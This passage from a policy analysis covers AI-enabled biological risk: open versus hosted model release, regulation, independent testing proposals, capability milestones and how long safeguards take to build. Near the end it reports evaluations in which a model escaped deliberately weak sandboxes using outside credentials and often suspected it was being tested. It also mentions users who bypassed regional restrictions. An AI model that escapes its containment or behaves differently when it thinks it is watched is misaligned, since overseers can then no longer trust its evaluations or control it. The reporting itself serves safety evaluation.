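The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, controlled access did best in 32.3% of cases instead of 18.3%. It also did much better when opportunistic misuse was high. Open weights with safeguards do well partly because even removable safeguards deter casual misusers.

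For biology, the result depends on *I*. Commey's main assumption is a loss of 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. By his figures, controlled access would rank above releasing those weights immediately if the loss rose above about 0.73 and everything else stayed the same. He uses no value above 0.65 in his main set of runs. Someone who thinks an open model could contribute to a pandemic would choose a much larger number, and Commey leaves users of his model to supply a value for the harm from a catastrophe.

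Defenders also need time to turn access into protection. If they take time to deploy it at an average rate μ, and adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, the chance that defenders finish first is at most

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}$$

Suppose adversaries need four months on average (λ = 3 per year), in line with SecureBio's estimate of the lag. Defenders who can update DNA screening software in an average of one month would finish first 80% of the time. If they needed an average of two years to develop a vaccine, they would finish first only about 14% of the time. Defenders have better odds in computing, the field Commey draws his examples from, because a patch can protect people within days.

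### The case for openness and the case for holding back

Open models let scientists inspect and adapt the model, keep confidential data on their own computers and work without a company's permission. These benefits matter most to people excluded from hosted services. Even if no trusted-access programme accepted the virology group in Senegal, the group could run an open model, provided it had the hardware.

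Defenders sometimes need an open model. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' real commands because their safeguards classified the material as an attack. The company finished the work with an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. A public health laboratory studying an unusual outbreak could face the same refusals. It could avoid them by arranging emergency access to a hosted model in advance, or by keeping a vetted model on its own computers.

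The suspension of Fable 5 is another argument for open models, which nobody can take away in the middle of an experiment. Scientists all over the world lost access to Fable 5 because one government was concerned about software vulnerabilities.

The argument against open release also starts from the fact that nobody can take the model back, even from an attacker. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

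Supporters of openness reply, often correctly, that one more release changes little when similar models are already available. A developer can test this by comparing an altered version of its model with altered versions of existing ones. But the argument doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of ability, and it has the same weakness as a moving baseline for uplift, since each developer can cite the last release to justify a slightly more capable one.

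In biology, it seems better not to release a model openly if an altered version would cross a threshold such as CB-1, unless open models with the same abilities already exist. The possible harm is very large, the developer can't reverse an open release, and evidence about practical uplift takes months to arrive. Weaker models don't raise the same concern, and restricting them would give up real benefits for little safety. This position would change if researchers showed that filtering reliably keeps dangerous biology out of large models.

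Commercial interests can favor either restricted or open release, so companies are not neutral judges of their own releases. Commey notes that a company that sells hosted access profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights may gain customers and influence while other people are harmed by misuse. *MAIAM* places Anthropic and OpenAI in the first group for their frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face in the second.

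### Who can compel a decision

Most release decisions still depend on company policies. The four frameworks compared earlier require biological assessments, but a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Public criticism may discourage such changes, but outsiders can't force a company to keep such a pledge.

The table compares the main rules that governments have written or sponsored with the order of June 2026.

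| Rule | Biological evaluation | Outside audit | Delay or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act requires evaluation of systemic risks; the code includes chemical and biological ones | The code generally expects independent evaluators, with exceptions | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, by their own methods | Not required; they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | None |
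| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Not required | None |
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | An external auditor, voluntarily | Nothing enforceable |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | None | None | The government can stop foreign nationals from using a model |

Among these rules, the EU's are the strongest written for AI. They presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and they cover open-weight models above that level. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code or by other means. A recall would work well for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, it could stop the developer from distributing more copies but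 would not remove those people had already downloaded.

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth about $1 trillion, as Anthropic was in July. More usefully, the law lets the state's attorney general enforce the promises a company publishes. A company can still change a promise, but it must publish and explain the change.

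New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Neither state approves models before release.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The auditor could check whether a company follows its own policy, something few of the other rules provide for. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored the auditor would face no legal penalty.

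Only the export order took a frontier model away from the public, and it is poorly suited to biology. It restricts access by nationality rather than intent, so as written it would have stopped a Canadian vaccine researcher but not an American attacker. It also came with no published test that a developer could pass. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* finds that governments recognise restricting the release of open weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for doing it. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify such restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act if the evidence changed.

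### SecureBio's proposals for independent testing

SecureBio wants the United States to set up independent testing before a model with dangerous biological abilities leads to another hurried decision. Companies now decide which outside evaluators get access, and often what those evaluators can test, and companies don't have to act on the results.

Its first proposal is to require independent biological evaluations of any model that the US federal government buys or uses. Developers that submitted a model for testing and addressed the risks that testing revealed would also get some protection from lawsuits. The government is a large customer, so the requirement could influence companies even without a general licensing law. It would have little influence on a foreign developer that publishes weights and doesn't sell to the government.

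The legal protection needs limits, because a company might otherwise choose an easy test, fix one minor problem and then claim protection for a much larger harm. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting someone other than the developer choose the tests, and by withdrawing protection from a company that hides results or ignores a serious finding.

SecureBio also wants standard tests, run the same way on every model, so that scores can be compared across companies. It offers its own BioTIER as an example, so it has an interest in the outcome. A standard set would need to include studies of people as well as benchmarks.

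The third proposal is to withhold advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. For hosted models, this would extend Anthropic's approach with Fable 5 to the whole industry. For open-weight models, it would amount to a ban on publishing any model above whatever capability level the government chose, because the developer cannot verify users once the weights are public.

A 2026 Virginia law told a legislative commission to study whether independent expert bodies could check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that pass. The checks would be voluntary, so the seal would work only if customers, insurers or public agencies insisted on it. An evaluator paid by the companies it judges would have a reason to be lenient, and the state would need a way to remove evaluators that approved unsafe models.

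Even good independent tests would not settle who has the authority to declare that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, or what must happen next. SecureBio leaves both questions to policymakers, who could answer them in advance by naming the agency that decides, the evidence it must publish and the time a developer has to respond. The next order would then come with reasons and a way to have it lifted.

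## Comparing safeguards with expected capability milestones

An agency with the power to stop a release would need to know which abilities to watch for, and how long the safeguards against each one take to build. Five milestones cover most of the abilities that would call for new safeguards:

- **Expert answers:** a model answers questions about known biology and chemistry as well as specialists do.
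- **Help for novices:** people with basic technical training get much further towards a weapon with a model than without one.
- **Replacing rare experts:** a capable team can develop something new without the scarce specialist it would otherwise need.
- **Unattended research:** a system designs, runs and interprets repeated experiments with little human involvement.
- **Open copies:** anyone can download a model that has one of these abilities.

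### Which milestones models have reached

Models were giving expert answers in biology by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). More recent models score 55% to 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. There is less evidence on chemistry, and most of it is expert opinion. Two of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, so models have probably reached this milestone in chemistry too.

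Models clearly help novices with tasks on a computer. It is unclear whether they help much in a laboratory, because the 153-person trial neither found a large benefit nor ruled one out. Anthropic nevertheless judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That judgment is a sensible basis for choosing safeguards, but nobody has demonstrated such help in a laboratory.

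No model has been shown to replace rare experts. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of its latest planning exercises, one of which concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in that exercise said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without it, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but objects that the company hasn't explained what score would have changed it.

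AI has so far carried out research only partly unattended, and only for harmless work. GPT-5 chose nearly 30,000 recipes for making a protein, but Ginkgo's staff loaded the materials and fixed problems. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent.

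Open models that give expert answers are already available. If open models trail hosted ones by about four months, today's open models should be much more capable than the hosted models that novices used in the 2025 laboratory trial. Anyone who downloads one could then get whatever practical help those hosted models gave. There is no public evidence of an open model that can replace rare experts or do unattended research on dangerous pathogens.

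### SecureBio's index of biological capability

SecureBio tracks progress with its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on several tests into one number. The tests range from troubleshooting experiments to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio runs them under identical conditions and publishes the results on a dashboard, which covers models released by nine companies over more than three years.

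The index uses the same method as Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In simplified form:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better should score 88%. Because every test is on the same scale, researchers can compare models that took different tests, and can add harder tests when models start getting everything right on the old ones.

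SecureBio reports that the index has risen clearly with successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family, but only because their developers added safeguards that refuse risky questions. A model that refuses 60% of a test and gets 70% of the remaining questions right scores 28% overall, which is a poor measure of what it could do if someone got round the refusals.

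SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on human pathology and molecular biology. After SecureBio corrected for refusals, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better, and those two models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. The correction is imperfect because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than those it refuses.

SecureBio also compares biological ability with cyber ability and expects biology to follow the same course. The comparison is good evidence that models will keep getting better at the tests, but weaker evidence about how dangerous they will become, because a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, while a biological attack requires physical work. No level of the index corresponds to a milestone. In *SecureBio AI* (2026), Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio is trying to go beyond testing whether a model knows biology and test whether it expands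 harmful capabilities.

### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) describes the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. A panel of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

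| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The estimated risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in one scenario and fell from 1.25% to 0.4% in another, although people often quote these results as a single sequence. In the second scenario, safeguards removed about 90% of the added risk. They included keeping the weights of frontier models private as well as protecting the models against jailbreaks, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't describe a world with capable open models.

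The superforecasters were less worried about the VCT result. Their median estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7%, while the experts' estimate increased fivefold.

The panel expected AI to match the virologists much later than it did. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

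The experts' forecast does not establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%, because they may have assumed that a model this good at troubleshooting would also be very useful in a laboratory. In the companion study of the 2025 laboratory trial, forecasters expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on tests and overestimated how much models would help novices in that trial. The first error suggests that dangerous abilities could arrive early, and the second that a high test score may matter less than experts thought.

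*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives another estimate, based on historical cases, expert opinion and the record of similar events. It estimates that if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how severe the epidemic would be.

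The 2025 laboratory trial can't rule out an increase of this size, because the upper end of its uncertainty range for how much models raised the success rate is about 11 percentage points.

Forecast dates depend on how the milestone is defined. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, gives median dates of late 2025 for basic help to novices, late 2026 for advanced help to experts doing new research, and early 2028 for advanced help to novices. Anthropic's precautions are consistent with the first date, but no laboratory proof supports it. The second date is near, and Anthropic's November assessment suggests that models are still somewhat short of that milestone.

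According to The Irish Times, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects a sudden jump in AI's biological ability within a year of September 2026, comparable to the one Mythos showed in hacking. The forecast is hard to check without agreement on what counts as a jump.

These dates and percentages are most useful for deciding how early to prepare, but they are a poor basis for calculating the risk of a particular release. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) could not say whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model helps with a specific step of a cyberattack. A similar estimate is probably harder in biology, where there is almost no data from real attacks.

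### Will hands-on skill remain the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that better answers from AI will change little because an attacker still needs practical skill and materials. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. In the 2025 trial, very few novices completed the core tasks even though they were given a laboratory and materials, which supports his view.

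There is also little overlap between people who want to commit mass murder and people who know how to do it. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first thing to explain about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could remove this protection by giving expertise to malicious but otherwise average people.

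Better models could correct the wrong advice that held back some novices in the trial. They could not give someone steady hands or the experience to recognize unhealthy cells, though they might help identify such cells in photographs.

Automation can replace some of the hands-on work, as it did when a laboratory robot assembled DNA from a model's instructions. But someone still has to own the robot, supply it and keep it working, or persuade a cloud laboratory to accept the job. For an attacker without a laboratory, automation may mostly change the obstacle from lacking the skill to getting past a customer check.

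Some AI users already have laboratory skills. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. The people in Anthropic's five published case studies were working scientists who had bypassed regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic could not tell whether any of them meant harm. If any did, a lack of laboratory skill could not be relied on to stop them.

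The risk can also grow while the bottleneck remains. In the earlier five-stage example, an attacker had a 10% chance of succeeding at each of the four stages after planning. Raising each of those chances to 15% would make overall success about five times as likely. If controls on materials kept the chance of acquiring them at 10% while the other three rose to 15%, overall success would be about 3.4 times as likely.

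The sceptics are therefore probably right about today's untrained novices, but their argument is a weak reason to delay controls on materials, which remain hard to get partly because suppliers check their customers. Researchers could test the rest of the argument by repeating the 2025 trial with current models and giving a third group access to automated equipment. If novices still failed with the best models but succeeded with the equipment, practical skill would be the main obstacle, and customer checks at cloud laboratories would become more urgent.

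### Safeguards for each milestone

The table lists the measures in use or proposed for each milestone. "Working" means a measure is in use and appears to be effective. "Partial" means it exists but has a serious gap. "Proposed" means someone has described it but it is not in general use, and "absent" means no workable version exists.

| Milestone | Evaluation that could detect it | Access rule | Form of release | Outside control |
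|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers | Working for biology: question tests such as the VCT | Partial: some hosted models refuse dangerous questions, others answer them | Partial: hosted release with safeguards, but open models give many of the same answers | Partial: DNA screening and controls on chemical ingredients |
| Help for novices | Partial: laboratory trials, which are slow and have been too small | Partial: classifiers against known weapons, at some companies | Partial: hosted release, where the company chooses it | Partial: certified DNA suppliers, for federally funded US buyers from October 2027 |
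| Replacing rare experts | Partial: planning exercises, with no stated pass mark | Partial: vetting of scientists by Anthropic and OpenAI | Partial: restricted and vetted versions of one model, by Anthropic's choice | Proposed: secure storage of dangerous pathogen data, and pooled warnings from companies |
| Unattended research | Partial: tests of separate steps and of escapes from closed environments | Partial: limits on materials and equipment in individual laboratories | Partial: OpenAI requires safeguards during development | Proposed: thorough customer checks at all cloud laboratories |
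| Open copies | Partial: tests of altered versions, which few developers run | Absent: nobody can vet the users of a downloaded model | Proposed: keep weights private above an agreed threshold | Partial: the same controls on DNA and chemicals |

The only measure marked "working" detects a milestone that models passed in 2025. Detecting when models can replace rare experts may get harder as models improve, because evaluators have so far judged models against human specialists. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* calls understanding models that exceed all human experts a pressing problem. Evaluators could ask a model to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done, then run the harmless ones to check the predictions.

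A different problem with tests of unattended research is that the model may suspect it is being tested. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping a deliberately weak closed environment. The model used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so it might behave differently in a laboratory it believed was real.

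Each company decides most of its access rules for itself. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and passes those requests to Opus 5, though it blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. GovAI proposes that requirements should rise within a capability tier, which would turn such choices into commitments.

There is no access rule for open copies because developers can't control who uses a model once it has been downloaded, however hard they try. The other measures in that row therefore matter more. An agreed threshold would have to apply before release, and controls on materials would have to work on people who have a model without any safeguards.

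### What has to start before the milestone

Suppose a hosted model reaches a milestone in month 0 and open models follow in month 4. A measure that takes *T* months to build will be ready when open copies arrive only if work starts by

$$\text{latest start} = L - T$$

where *L* is the lag in months. A negative result means that work has to start before the hosted model reaches the milestone.

Recent experience gives rough values for *T*. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) promised a broader programme of trusted access "soon". By September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) offered vetted users a model with safeguards designed for work in the life sciences. That took about three months, although the company could build on its existing programme for cyber defenders. The 2025 laboratory trial took more than a year. The US government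 issued its new rules on DNA 15 months after the original deadline, and they will take another 11 months to phase in, so they will take full effect about 26 months after that deadline.

| Measure | Time needed | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting programme | 3 months | 1 month before | 1 month after | 4 months after | 9 months after |
| DNA screening rules, once issued | 11 months | 9 months before | 7 months before | 4 months before | 1 month after |
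| Laboratory trial | 12 months | 10 months before | 8 months before | 5 months before | At the milestone |
| DNA screening rules, including the delay | 26 months | 24 months before | 22 months before | 19 months before | 14 months before |

Each entry gives the latest start relative to the milestone. If open copies appear four months after a hosted model reaches the milestone, only the vetting programme can wait until the milestone to start. It would then open in month 3, leaving defenders only one month to use the model before open copies appeared. To give them three months, the developer would have to start the programme two months before the milestone.

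The lag is uncertain. The estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI Security Institute is for hacking and is based on tests of two open models. The lag could grow for specialised biology tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that private data will widen the gap between open and proprietary models. Isomorphic Labs, for example, attributes large gains in its drug design system partly to unreleased data.

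The government and researchers would still have to act before the milestone if the lag were somewhat longer than four months. Even with a lag of ten months, the upper end of the range the institute found in 2025, the government would have to issue its screening rules a month before the milestone, and researchers would have to start their trial two months before it. With a lag of a year, both could wait until the milestone, provided the government then issued its rules without delay.

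Nobody may notice when month 0 arrives. The laboratory trial tested models from the summer of 2025 and published its results in February 2026. With a four-month lag, open models would have caught up with the tested ones around the end of 2025. If the trial had found a large benefit, people could already have downloaded models that provided it. Evaluators could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and trained staff ready between trials, and by testing single steps first.

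Acting early can be wasteful if a milestone arrives late or never. That risk is small for DNA screening, which also stops attackers who don't use AI, and for a laboratory trial that costs about $2 million. It is larger for limits on open models, because scientists lose useful tools as soon as the limits apply. Governments could therefore introduce screening now and agree in advance which test results would lead them to restrict open releases.
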